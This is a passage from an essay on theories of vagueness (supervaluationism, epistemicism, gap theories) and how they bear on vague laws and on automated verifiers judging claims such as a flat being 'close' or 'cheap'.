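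Someone who found supervaluationism too strict might accept a claim when a large majority of precisifications support it. List and colleagues give the majority needed to avoid contradictions, which is more than two thirds for "close", "cheap" and "close and cheap". Suppose that the flat is close on eight out of ten precisifications, cheap on eight, and both on only six. The verifier accepts the first two claims and withholds a verdict on the third. It avoids contradiction but fails to draw an obvious conclusion. The required majority also rises with the number of connected claims. For ten independent claims and a summary that all ten are true, it is more than ten elevenths. Only requiring unanimity, as supervaluationism does, guarantees that the verifier can also accept whatever follows from the claims it has accepted.

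### Skateboards in the park

Courts have dealt with borderline cases for much longer than fact-checking programs have. Silk (2019), in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, argues that which theory of vagueness is correct matters less to courts than philosophers of law often suppose.

Silk criticizes Scott Soames's argument that epistemicists can't explain why vague laws are useful. Suppose an ordinance bans vehicles from a park, skateboards are a borderline case, and a judge has to decide whether the ban covers them. It makes sense to allow skateboards if the council wanted to reduce pollution, but to ban them if it wanted to prevent accidents on crowded paths. Soames thinks the judge can follow the council's purpose only if the meaning of "vehicle" leaves the case open. On the epistemic theory, the word already covers skateboards or already excludes them, so the judge should go by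 whichever is more probable. Soames thinks that skateboards are probably vehicles, and that the judge would therefore have to apply the ban whatever the council wanted.

Silk replies that the council's purpose may help fix what "vehicle" means in the ordinance. Epistemicists say that meaning depends on use, and the reasons people use a word are part of its use. Evidence about the purpose is therefore evidence about where the hidden boundary lies. This answers Soames, but it makes the boundary depend on what a few councillors had in mind on one occasion. MacFarlane's argument about what speakers and listeners can share is strongest against hidden boundaries of that kind.

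Endicott holds that vagueness makes the law indeterminate in some cases, and that epistemicism would rule this out. Silk thinks this confuses the meaning of a word with the content of the law. A legal system could have a rule allowing judges in borderline cases to proceed as if the word applied or as if it didn't, so there would be no single right decision even if the word had an exact boundary. Conversely, somebody who denies that ordinary words have exact boundaries could still accept a legal rule requiring judges to proceed as if the word had one exact meaning.

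The worry that vague laws are arbitrary doesn't depend on the theory either. Silk adapts Endicott's example of an argument that nobody can break a rule against driving on bald tyres, because a new tyre is not bald and losing one molecule of rubber never makes a tyre bald. Drivers can break the rule, but some will have borderline tyres. If a court convicts one of these drivers, it is little comfort to hear that the tyres were bald but nobody could have known it. The conviction would look just as arbitrary if there were no fact about whether the tyres were bald.

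### Does the same hold for verification?

Whether a borderline claim has an unknowable truth value or none makes little difference to somebody who reads the verdicts. A renter who learns that a flat is borderline is in the same position either way. But Silk's argument relies partly on what judges are allowed to do, and a verifier usually has a different job. A judge must decide the case, and the decision can change how the court uses the word from then on, whereas a verifier can withhold a verdict and isn't expected to change how English is used.

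The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes Hrafn Asgeirsson's distinction between two questions about a borderline case of drunk driving. A judge is no better than anyone else at answering "Is this drunk driving?", but may be better at answering "Should we count this as drunk driving?", because a judge knows more about what the lawmakers intended. A verifier normally has to answer only the first kind of question. But if a renter with a bad knee asks it to choose suitable flats, it can also answer the second kind, and the renter's needs then matter more than any theory of vagueness.

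The theory can still make a difference if a rule mentions truth. A regulation might fine letting agents who call a flat close when this is not true. At 650 metres, a gap theorist's verifier can establish that the claim is not true, since it is neither true nor false, and can report the agent. An epistemicist's verifier can't, because it can't rule out that the claim is true. If the regulation fined agents only when the claim was false, neither verifier could report the agent. Its drafters could avoid the dispute by fining agents only for claims that are clearly false. With the range of cut-offs from 600 to 800 metres, agents would then be fined for the same flats under both theories, those more than 800 metres from the station.
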